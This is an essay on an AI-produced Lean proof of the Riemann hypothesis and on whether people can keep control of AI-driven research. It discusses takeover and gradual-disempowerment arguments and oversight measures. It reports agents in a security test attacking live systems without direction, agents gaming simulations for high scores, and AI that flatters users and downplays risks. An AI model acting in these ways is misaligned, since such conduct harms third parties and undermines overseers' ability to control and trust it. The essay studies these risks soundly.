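Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November. He published no paper, only about 17 million lines of code in the proof language Lean. Reading one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would take 16 years. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one of the more than 175,000 files contained any comments.

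*Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the length of a written version of the proof at 60,000 pages. Alpöge first said it ran to more than 250,000 pages but later called that figure a joke, according to the same article.

The outline is much shorter. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the code, the argument first puts an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the primes. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would contradict that limit, so there are none. The function's symmetry then rules out zeros to the left, apart from the known exceptions. The hard part is proving the limit, which requires several advanced areas of number theory.

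### What a proof checker establishes

A proof checker such as Lean's has a fixed set of rules for deriving one statement from others. If the rules allow every step of a proof, the theorem follows from the system's axioms, or basic assumptions. The checker applies the rules mechanically, so a proof can pass even if nobody finds it illuminating.

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) The certification rests on four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days before the release:

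1. The formal statement has to mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code has to compile without errors.
3. It has to prove exactly that statement.
4. The proof has to be valid, and not exploit a bug in Lean.

Machines can do most of the work in the last three. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one checker took less than 28 minutes. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added an extra assumption.

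People have to check that a formal statement matches the claim it is meant to express. If a file titled "Riemann hypothesis" stated only that the first thousand zeros lie on the critical line, a proof of that statement would pass every checker but establish only what Alan Turing had already settled with a computer in the 1950s.

A formal statement can also claim too much. Riemann's function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, far from the line, so the statement must exclude these points. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines the statements in Alpöge's release, which also cover a family of related functions. In two of the statements, changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" would include zeros that are not on the line. The statement would then be false and could have no valid proof, which makes this mistake less dangerous than claiming too little, where a valid proof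 can still exist.

This risk is very small for the Riemann hypothesis itself. Loeffler and Stoll published a formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. The statements about the related functions came with the release, so they needed closer checking.

A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that an explanation in ordinary language is correct. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who showed that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to its written proof. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but mathematicians who study the written version may be learning an argument that no machine has checked.

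### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. Volunteers had already tried deleting unused code from the original, but Jay reports that this would have removed only about 8 per cent, and their version never compiled.

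Rewriting the proof made it much easier to check. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud server, and the new version takes one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core machine.

Shortening the code helped less with understanding, because short code can still be unclear. Sernau's group also released a readable edition with explanations and a guide to the files, which has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact edition. Jay estimates that the compact code corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but this relies on Alpöge's joke about 250,000 pages. Using 60,000 instead gives about 310 pages. Neither estimate is reliable, since a line of compact code probably does more than a line of the original.

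Rubinstein had written a draft guide with the help of three AI systems, and by 22 November it was 265 pages long. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements in the language of classical number theory, but proves none of them outright. The guide let mathematicians see within days how some of the large pieces fit together, though they still relied on Lean to check the pieces themselves.

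Buzzard summed up the situation by saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). The mathematician Terence Tao had argued that summer that his field should care less about who proves a theorem first and more about "digestion", which includes explaining and refereeing the result and finding the right proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute reportedly takes a similar view and will not pay the Millennium Prize for the Riemann hypothesis until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it (AIAIAI.FYI, *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic*, 2026).

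People can use the theorem in the meantime. In 1976 Gary Miller found a fast test for whether a number is prime, which is always right if a generalized form of the hypothesis is true. Alpöge's proof covers that form, so anyone can now run the test with complete confidence. For a hundred-digit number, the test has to try the whole numbers up to about 106,000. Mathematicians who want to use the proof's methods on a different problem have to understand them first, or ask a machine to apply them.

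### Whether science can slip out of human control

The Riemann proof is hard to follow mostly because it is long and draws on so much mathematics. The philosopher Paul Humphreys was concerned with a deeper kind of difficulty. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

1. Scientific instruments have long replaced human senses, but people still did the reasoning, so science remained a human activity.
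2. Computers can represent the world in ways of their own. People design a neural network, but the network forms its internal representations during training.
3. People can stay in charge if they can translate the relevant parts into terms they understand.
4. For some systems they cannot. Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to someone if that person's nature makes it impossible to know everything relevant about it.
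5. Science that relies on such systems can therefore slip out of human control.

Ratti gives two conditions for what he calls "epistemic control", both of which can be met to different degrees. The first, tracking, requires a method to respond to the standards that scientists in the field accept. The second, tracing, requires that at least some scientists can follow how the method reached its result.

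One of his examples is a neural network that sorts medical images by whether they show cancer. It might do this very accurately by using non-medical information in the images. Suppose one hospital treats most of a city's cancer patients, and its scanner prints a small mark in the corner of every picture. A network that had learned to look for the mark would do well in that city and fail everywhere else. Tracking fails because the mark has nothing to do with cancer itself, and if nobody can trace the network's decision, nobody finds out until patients get the wrong diagnosis.

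Ratti replies to Humphreys that scientists can keep meaningful control over important parts of the process outside the network. In the cancer example, doctors could choose more varied training images and insist on a test in another city, even if they didn't understand the network. He adds that using machine learning can also lead scientists into subtle choices of method that change what their science aims at. A field that got used to judging its models only by their predictions might eventually stop looking for explanations.

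People can reasonably trust a machine they use as a tool without understanding how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain, and they had good reason to trust it. The case for trust is weaker in autonomous research, where machines would also choose the data and design the tests. Jedlička thinks the scientist's role can already shrink to little more than setting an objective, prompting the system and supervising it.

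People could still set the standards that results have to meet, as they did with Buzzard's four tests. But Lean works only for mathematics, and in other fields it is harder to find a test that machines cannot pass for the wrong reasons. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, warn that AI agents are particularly good at exploiting flaws in a simulation to score highly without achieving the real aim. They add that old data can show that two things go together, but cannot show that one causes the other unless researchers make further assumptions.

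Understanding matters more for trust in medicine than in mathematics because a treatment that worked in one group of patients may fail in the next, while a theorem stays true wherever people use it. Someone who knows why the treatment worked has a better chance of predicting such a failure.

### Interpreting the work of superior minds

Ted Chiang's short story *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, which Nature published in 2000, imagines what might be left for human scientists. It takes the form of an editorial in a journal that has received no original research for 25 years. Genetically enhanced "metahumans" now make all the discoveries and share them directly from brain to brain, while ordinary people get only rough translations.

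Human scientists have become interpreters of metahuman science. Some study the translations, some reverse-engineer metahuman products, and others observe metahuman laboratories from a distance. The editorial defends this as real science and suggests that people might notice uses that the metahumans have overlooked. People in this world can trust and use many things, but their understanding of them is always decades behind.

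The story assumes that the metahumans' ideas lose most of their content when translated into human language, and that no amount of teaching makes up for this. It also assumes that the metahumans have little interest in explaining themselves but let people examine their work, and that society still pays scientists to study it.

Chiang does not argue for these assumptions, and the first two may not hold for AI. Mathematicians who studied the Riemann proof in late November were interpreting a finished text, but Alpöge had helped create it, and readers could ask AI systems for help with any line they did not understand. If machines could explain everything at whatever level a reader needed, scientists could learn from them as students do, instead of having to work out what the results mean unaided, like archaeologists.

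### Losing the ability to follow

Even if AI explains its results patiently, people need to know enough to follow the explanations, and AI could reduce the number who do. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 model of "knowledge collapse" by the economist Daron Acemoglu and co-authors. In this model, if AI gives people less reason to learn about their own particular circumstances, society may lose the human knowledge it needs for deeper progress.

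Suppose 1,000 doctors each add one useful observation a year to their field's shared knowledge, and every year 5 per cent of that knowledge goes out of date or is lost when doctors retire. The total settles at 20,000 observations. If AI answers questions so well that half the doctors stop investigating for themselves, the total falls towards 10,000. It takes about 14 years to reach 15,000, so the loss could go unnoticed for a long time. If having less shared knowledge also makes investigation harder, still more doctors will give it up.

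Each doctor's choice to rely on the AI's advice is sensible, because it helps her patient. The effect on shared knowledge depends on whether machines also add to it in a form that people can learn from. If they do, it could grow even as fewer doctors contribute.

There is some direct evidence that people lose skills when they rely on AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who examine the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations before their clinics introduced an AI that points out suspicious spots, and in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without the AI after it was introduced. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop.

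Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Students who could use an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48 per cent better on math practice problems. In a later exam without it, they did 17 per cent worse than students who had never had access. This is stronger evidence, but it concerns beginners who failed to learn something rather than experts who forgot it.

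Many mathematicians fear the same for their own students. On 11 September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) reproduces in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week.

The Fields medallists accept that AI can solve major open problems. They object that AI companies treat solved problems as a measure of ability, whereas for mathematicians solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. According to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), they argue that a new idea needs years of talks, discussion and simplification before students can learn it, and sometimes centuries to become a widely used tool. Hurried announcements leave no time to identify what is new or to credit earlier work. They add that teachers set problems mainly to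 develop the abilities students need for research.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who did not sign, gives a good example of that last point. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He wrote down cubes and took the differences between neighbours, then the differences between those:

- 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
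- 7, 19, 37, 61
- 12, 18, 24
- 6, 6

He noticed that taking differences of *n*th powers gives a constant row after *n* rounds, and that the constant is *n*! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). This did not help him with Fermat, but it helped him understand the subject much better when he met it again in class. He would not have gained that understanding if a machine had given him a proof.

Gowers agrees that mathematics is in crisis. He objects to the idea that understanding is the proper goal and solving problems only a means to it, because some excellent mathematicians, including himself, lean towards the opposite view. The loss may be worse for them, because mathematicians whose goal is understanding still have plenty to do after a machine has found the proof.

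The declaration shows that leading mathematicians expect harm, but it doesn't measure any. The signatories have a stake in how their profession works, but they also know firsthand how mathematical ideas pass from one generation to the next.

### Machines that explain and teach

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding has kept changing, as mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbols and then to computer-assisted proofs. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen says it may take "a village" of mathematicians to interpret what an AI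 produces, which he does not necessarily see as a problem.

The Riemann proof is only partly comparable to the classification. The person who wrote each part of the classification presumably understood it, so mathematicians collectively had all the knowledge before anyone tried to put it together. With the Riemann proof, they had to start by working out parts that no person had ever understood.

But AI can speed that up too. It helped Rubinstein produce the first 164 pages of his guide within a day of the release, and it helped Sernau's group write the readable edition. It can also save people from studying something that is wrong. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page attempt at the same problem, which was written without AI. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within about eight hours.

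AI can also teach without doing the student's work. In the Turkish experiment, a third group used a version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers. These students did 127 per cent better on the practice problems, and in the exam they did about as well as students who had never used AI. The better design removed most of the harm, but it did not improve the students' unaided mathematics. The experiment used a 2023 model, and current models may well teach better.

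An AI's explanation can seem clear and still be wrong, which is a particular danger when no human knows the subject. In mathematics, a fairly good test of whether a student understands an argument is whether they can say which step would fail if one assumption changed, or prove a similar theorem without help. The proof checker Lean can check the answer. In other sciences, the student would have to predict the result of a new experiment.

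Even with good teaching, people would need time to learn the results. The Purdue swarms already produced results faster than people could review them, and learning a result usually takes longer than reviewing it. Suppose machines proved 100 theorems as deep as the Riemann hypothesis every year, and a good mathematician with an excellent AI tutor could learn one proof a year. A hundred mathematicians could learn all the proofs between them, but each would learn only 1 per cent. They would also have to want to spend a year learning a proof that a machine had already found.

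## Whether people can stay in control of progress they do not make

People might still decide what machines work on even if they cannot learn everything the machines discover. Control over research is the power to set its goals, correct it when it goes wrong and stop it. Agency is the power to shape one's circumstances by one's own choices, and people can have either control or agency without the other.

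Suppose the 100,000 residents of a city vote every year on the goals of an AI system that assigns their housing, jobs and medical care. They can overrule its decisions or switch it off, so together they have control. But a woman who wants to become a nurse and live near her sister has little agency, because the system sends her to work in a warehouse across town and she has only one vote in 100,000.

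In a second city, machines run all research and nobody can redirect or stop them. They have made the residents rich and otherwise leave them alone. The same woman can train as a nurse and move in next door to her sister. She has plenty of agency, but nobody in the city has control, and she keeps her freedom only as long as the machines' work doesn't interfere with it.

People don't give up agency just by letting a machine decide something. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI chatbots, distinguishes disempowerment from deference. A patient who takes an AI's sound advice about a treatment she wants still has agency, but she has lost some if the AI has given her a false picture of her illness.

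In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) apply a similar test to humanity as a whole. They define permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course, with no realistic way to regain it. This could happen even if everyone stayed alive and prosperous. People who delegate decisions to a machine keep control as long as they can overrule it, replace it or change the rules.

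### The missile crisis in 31 hours

Correcting a mistake takes time, and rapid progress would leave less of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining that everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 took place in the ten years after 1925.

If events from 1925 onward had happened ten times faster, physicists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic test would have followed in early 1927. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, would have begun in late 1928 and taken 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum, and a Soviet submarine officer, Vasily Arkhipov, would have had less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert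 Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

The difficulty is that faster research does not speed up human brains. If people also thought, argued and voted ten times as fast, 20 minutes would be as good as three hours and 20 minutes, and history would take the same course. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the mismatch with a second version, in which the century takes its usual hundred years but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

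Institutions would have the same problem. In the compressed decade, a president's four-year term would cover 40 years of technological change. If a law took two years to pass and three more to show effects, legislators would go through 50 years' worth of change before they could learn from it.

In practice, the difficulty would probably vary by field, since research that needs physical tests would speed up less. A weapon that needs factories and test ranges would leave more time for debate than a piece of software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that AI could speed up safety research, and that it could become superhuman in a few fields long before it does so in general, which would give society longer to respond.

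AI advisers would help too, but only with part of a decision. A good one could have given Kennedy an excellent analysis within his 20 minutes, but two frightened governments would still not have had several days to calm down. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only that human decisions would struggle to keep pace with fast progress, not that fast progress would be worse overall than slow progress.

### Control taken by AI systems

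People could lose control because AI systems take it from them. Dung (2024), in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, argues that this will happen permanently by 2100. The argument has four premises:

1. Judging by AI's present abilities and rate of improvement, it is practically possible to build AI by then that could disempower humanity.
2. If it is possible, someone will build it, because the incentives are strong and coordination is hard.
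3. Some of this AI will be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from its designers', because alignment is technically difficult and many groups may try.
4. Disempowering humanity is useful for a wide range of misaligned goals, so such an AI would do it.

The conclusion needs all four premises. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be only 41 per cent. There is reason to doubt that someone will build whatever is possible, since scientists have refrained from cloning people. Sienicki and Sienicki also accept that more resources or continued operation could help an AI with many tasks, but they deny that every capable AI must therefore seek power.

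The claim that alignment is difficult has better support. In July 2026, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira, hundreds of OpenAI's agents in a cybersecurity test attacked the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said they had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed". The incident shows that a leading company could not reliably keep its agents within their task, but it is only weak evidence that AI would try to rule anyone.

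Automated research makes it harder to rule out that people will lose control to misaligned AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that recent AI systems have become harder to oversee and that nobody yet knows how to rely on AI to oversee other AI. If a misaligned system did much of the work on its successor, the successor could be misaligned too.

### Control in a few hands

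AI that obeys perfectly brings a different danger, because the people who command it could use it to take or keep power. Rulers today need soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. A ruler with a loyal automated army and civil service would need far fewer supporters. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people could probably use AI to take over before AI could take over by itself, since helping a group that already has some power is easier than starting with none.

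Research could become a source of such power. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that if companies need fewer human researchers, fewer people could end up controlling AI development. Suppose a company needs 1,000 researchers and 300 of them refuse to work on a system for spying on voters. The project slows down, and the public probably hears about it. If the company instead needs ten people and a million AI agents, its director has to persuade only those ten. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that computer scientists form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. They would have to do it soon, because they will lose most of their influence once machines can do their jobs.

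Explosive growth would also turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose a country's output after *t* years is 10/(5 − *t*), the hyperbolic path from the earlier table, and a rival follows the same path half a year behind. The leader's economy is 10 per cent larger at the start, 50 per cent larger after four years, twice as large after four and a half, and six times as large after 4.9. If both countries followed the same exponential path instead, still half a year apart, the ratio would stay constant.

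A leader gains lasting control only if it can use its advantage before others catch up or join forces against it. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that the price of a large research run falls every year, so more groups can afford one. This makes it harder to keep a monopoly, and harder for anyone, including a responsible government, to set the pace of progress.

### When institutions no longer need people

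People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions serve people largely because they need them, and that AI could end this need. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot run without human work and thought.
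3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and institutions drift away from what people want.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Drift in one institution spreads to the others.
6. With enough drift, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and may be unable even to support themselves.

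Kulveit and colleagues' best evidence that institutions depend on people comes from economics and political history. For more than a century, about 60 per cent of American output has gone to pay for labour, and consumers buy about 70 per cent of what the country produces. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which has given them reasons to provide schools and extend the vote. "Rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less.

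Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. If half the workers refuse to pay, it loses 40 per cent of its revenue and has to negotiate. If AI companies provide 95 per cent of its revenue and wage taxes only 5 per cent, the same protest costs it 2.5 per cent. Norway shows that oil wealth does not have to end democracy, but the country was already a democracy when it found oil, and it still needs its workers.

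The strongest objection is to the claim that people would lose economic influence. Tom Davidson of Forethought argues in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that people would lose their wages but still own capital. If machines earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and AI could invest on their behalf. If machines do earn wages, governments can tax those wages. He therefore expects wealth to concentrate among a few people, which would be bad but would not disempower everyone.

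Ownership is only as secure as the courts and police that enforce it, though, and those institutions might also come to depend less on people. Ownership can also become a formality. For example, Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, although he has almost no say over how the government spends it. But English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, so their history is a poor model for a loss of control that nobody resists.

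People could also lose influence while getting richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. If the economy grew 200-fold and people's share of it fell from 100 to 1 per cent, they would be twice as rich as before. The other 99 per cent might go to computing projects that no person had chosen or could understand. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford land, energy or food.

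Culture might drift for similar reasons. An ideology that ruins its followers has usually died out with them, but machines could keep spreading it without healthy human followers. Davidson thinks this is a good point, but he still expects people with money to decide what culture gets made, and others to copy those who are visibly doing well. That is only partly reassuring, because people's tastes come from the culture around them.

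Kulveit and colleagues illustrate how drift spreads with the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to influence both governments and public attitudes. They add that a remedy for one institution can weaken another. For example, if the state taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

The same connections could spread improvements, as when voters make a government restrain an industry. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes only the feedback that makes things worse. People have often resisted new machines. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union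 and China to take different paths because their laws and institutions differ.

This is a good objection to the idea that people would just watch. But the writers had bargaining power because the studios needed scripts, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking often did not last. Resistance is most likely to work while institutions still need the people who resist. Having countries take different paths would help only if the more cautious ones could withstand competition from the rest.

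The right to vote may not be enough to prevent the final loss of influence. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses the legal status of AI agents, responds to worries about disempowerment by arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But according to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), people could keep these powers and still lose the expertise and social standing they need to challenge a decision. Each decision that bypasses them leaves them less able to judge the next. For example, a parliament given two days to vote on a 4,000-page budget written by machines could reject it but would have no real alternative to offer.

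Davidson still doubts that the process would reach the people at the top. A few dozen people lead the main AI companies and the most powerful countries. Truthful AI advisers would warn them that they were about to lose control, and the group would be small enough to agree on a response. He guesses that well-aligned AI leaving everyone disempowered is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

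Davidson also constructs a stronger version of the argument. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several blocs of countries, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models for customers. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks. People who insist on truthful AI use it less and start fewer companies, so their influence shrinks. The scenario requires AI that is aligned well enough not to seize power but not well enough to give people honest warnings. Davidson suspects that this state would be unstable, since millions of AI systems would be working on alignment in the meantime. Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough, because the institutions that use the systems could still drift.

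The argument makes a good case that most people could lose their influence, but a weaker case that everyone would. The difference might not matter much to someone who owns no capital and holds no office.

### Control without reading every result

Research offers a small test of whether people can control work they cannot follow. Gusev and Bernal Neira, whose agents at Purdue produced results faster than they could review them, argue that keeping up and staying in control are different things. No chess player can follow the best chess programs, but people still decide what to use them for. The two researchers expect AI to move far ahead of people in some fields, and they think nobody can set the pace. They propose that control rest on four things instead:

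- machine checks, and reviews by other agents whose error rate people have measured
- people who set the goals of a research run and can stop it
- enough people who understand the field to audit a sample of the results, notice errors that many systems share and judge where the work should go
- guardrails where a correct result could do harm

Auditing samples works well for common mistakes. If agents produce 10,000 results a year and experts check 300 at random without finding an error, the experts can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 1 per cent of the results are wrong, which is good enough for much of science. But if a single result among the 10,000 were dangerous, the sample would have only a 3 per cent chance of including it.

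Setting the goals may give people very little control. At Purdue, people named a field and the agents chose the problems, and whoever chooses the problems sets a field's agenda. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes ways to measure how much of this choice AI companies have handed to agents. One is how autonomously agents carry out research tasks, on a scale from 0 to 5. Another is the share of computing power they can use for experiments of their own choosing without human approval. If that share rose from 1 per cent to 40 per cent in a year, people would have given up a lot of control, even if they still wrote the instructions.

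The power to stop an AI system is most useful when stopping it does little harm. A university can halt a large group of AI agents working on optimization and lose only a few days' results. A hospital that depends on an AI to schedule operations and order drugs may be unable to switch it off without endangering patients. People therefore need to maintain a working alternative, which costs money even in years when nobody uses it.

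Guardrails are necessary because reviewers normally ask whether a result is correct, new and useful, and a result can be dangerous because it is correct. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a drug-discovery model that generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours after researchers set it to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. They suggest placing guardrails at points that harmful work has to pass through: the companies that run the most capable models, the largest computing centres, and the laboratories and suppliers that control equipment and materials. Regulators and engineers can also refuse to use a result that nobody understands.

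They admit that none of this is secure. Some developers publish their models' trained parameters, and anyone who runs such a model can remove its safeguards. Rules about use also bind only those who accept them, so if one country's aviation regulator rejects an engine because no engineer can explain it, another country may approve it and gain cheaper flights.

The proposal is persuasive for mathematics and similar fields, where results can be checked well and a wrong or surprising one does little harm. It is much weaker for biology and AI research, where one result could matter more than thousands of others. It also depends on human experts, and a field that stopped training them could not quickly replace them. Gusev and Bernal Neira want more of these experts, though they concede they cannot yet say what the experts will do if agents also become better at auditing.

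### Which decisions can wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the argument that alignment is the only one of these problems worth working on now, and they accept it for some decisions but reject it for others. According to this argument, misaligned superintelligent AI would take over and make other preparations useless, while aligned superintelligent AI could solve the remaining problems better than people can.

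| Decision | When to make it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Which molecules to test as drugs | Mostly later | AI will soon search far more of them |
| How to manage nanotechnology | Mostly later | It will probably arrive late, though a few people should study it now |
| Who may command automated armies | Before | Anyone who seizes power with weaker AI will also control the stronger AI that follows |
| How rival countries will share power | Before | The winner of a race has no reason to share |
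| How to divide other star systems | Later, if countries agree now not to send settlers yet | A delay leaves time to get AI's advice |

Rival countries have a reason to share power only while none of them knows who will win. Suppose a country's satisfaction rises with the square root of its share of the world's power, so that four times the share is worth twice as much. A guaranteed 20 per cent share is then worth about 0.45, while a 20 per cent chance of having everything is worth only 0.2, so each country does better with the guarantee before the race ends. Once a country has won, it has everything, worth 1, and would lose by sharing. The countries therefore have to agree before there is a winner, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that the agreement would bind the winner afterwards.

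Other decisions have to come early because institutions are slow. Countries can take years to negotiate a treaty, and the last major agreement on outer space has barely changed in nearly 60 years. Politicians and company heads usually serve for several years, so those in charge when AI research speeds up may still be in charge when their decisions matter most. Officials also need time to learn to use AI advice, and in 2025 many civil servants who handled sensitive work could not easily use the best models.

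Davidson is more willing to wait. He argues that gradual problems will be easier to understand once they appear, and that people will have powerful AI to help. He also thinks that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. This is a good argument for delegating decisions that people can later reverse, but it gives little support for letting AI choose who can reverse them.

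Deciding early also has a drawback, because people know less at that point. As a compromise, Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest that institutions could commit now to specific responses but act only when AI reaches a level that anyone can measure. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a similar trigger, such as when AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. The response could be modest, for example a temporary limit on how much computing power agents can use without approval.

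AI developers also have to decide in advance whom an AI should obey when its instructions conflict. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an AI that has to follow both the American Constitution and the president's orders, and then receives an order that may violate the Constitution. The developers could specify how sure the AI must be that an order is unconstitutional before it refuses. If they leave the question open until the government depends on the AI, the president who gave the order may decide whom the AI obeys.

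## What decides which technologies come first

Every plan for keeping control assumes that people can influence what gets invented and when. Some thinkers believe instead that technology follows its own path, and that inventors and governments at most decide who makes the next advance. If they are right, automated research will only speed up progress along that path; otherwise, whoever directs the research has a real choice about which technologies come first.

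### Whether technology follows its own path

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner describes the strongest form of technological determinism as the view that a society's technology is the basic condition that shapes everything else about it, and that changes in technology are the most important cause of social change. Karl Marx came close to this view when he wrote that the hand mill produces a society with feudal lords and the steam mill one with industrial capitalists.

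Both claims concern what technology does to society. Winner uses "autonomous technology" to label any view that technology is out of human control and sets its own course and speed. Technology can change society without being autonomous in this sense, since a country could freely choose to build railways and then find that they had changed the country in ways nobody wanted.

The best evidence that technology follows a fixed path is that people working separately often invent the same thing at about the same time. The anthropologist A. L. Kroeber found this for the telegraph, photography and the periodic law in chemistry, among others. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both had a telephone in 1876, and Kroeber thought that without them someone else would have had one by 1877 or 1878. After the bombing of Hiroshima, the physicist Werner Heisenberg similarly said that if Otto Hahn had not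 discovered nuclear fission, Enrico Fermi or Frédéric Joliot might have done so a few years later.

This is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable, but much weaker evidence that societies are. Bell and Gray lived in the same country and had the same knowledge of electricity. Kroeber claimed only that an invention follows from the state of a particular culture. A few years can also matter a great deal. Hahn discovered fission in 1938, and if the discovery had come four years later, the Second World War might well have ended before anyone had an atomic bomb.

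Some technologies took far longer than that to develop. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine and a cart that ran on wooden rails, which are the basic parts of a railway. But the engine remained a toy, and people used the cart only to wheel gods onto the stage in plays. Europe got its railways well over a thousand years later.

Deliberate restraint is less common. In 1974 molecular biologists agreed to stop some DNA experiments that they thought might be dangerous, which Winner called the first such moratorium in memory. They soon decided that existing safeguards were adequate. The refusal to clone people has lasted much longer, but cloning people would not help a country win a war or get rich.

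Rivalry probably explains much of the difference. Heisenberg observed that technical science made some nations so strong that others had to adopt it, even if their traditions did not incline them towards it. Over centuries, this pressure can make history look predetermined, because countries that refuse a decisive weapon or machine fall behind. Over a decade or two, and for technologies that don't decide wars or markets, people have much more choice.

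Winner's own view is between the two extremes. A few people make choices for everyone else, and the effects add up to something nobody chose. He gives the example of a badly built supertanker that breaks up and covers beaches in oil. Someone chose the ship's design, but the accident also resulted from decades of technical and social change that nobody chose. The Society Pages describes a related idea of his, "technological drift", in which people commit themselves to large technical systems so gradually that they don't notice how hard it will be to get out.

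Even if the completion conjecture is true and a civilization eventually gets every important capability, it could still get them in a different order.

### What steers automated research

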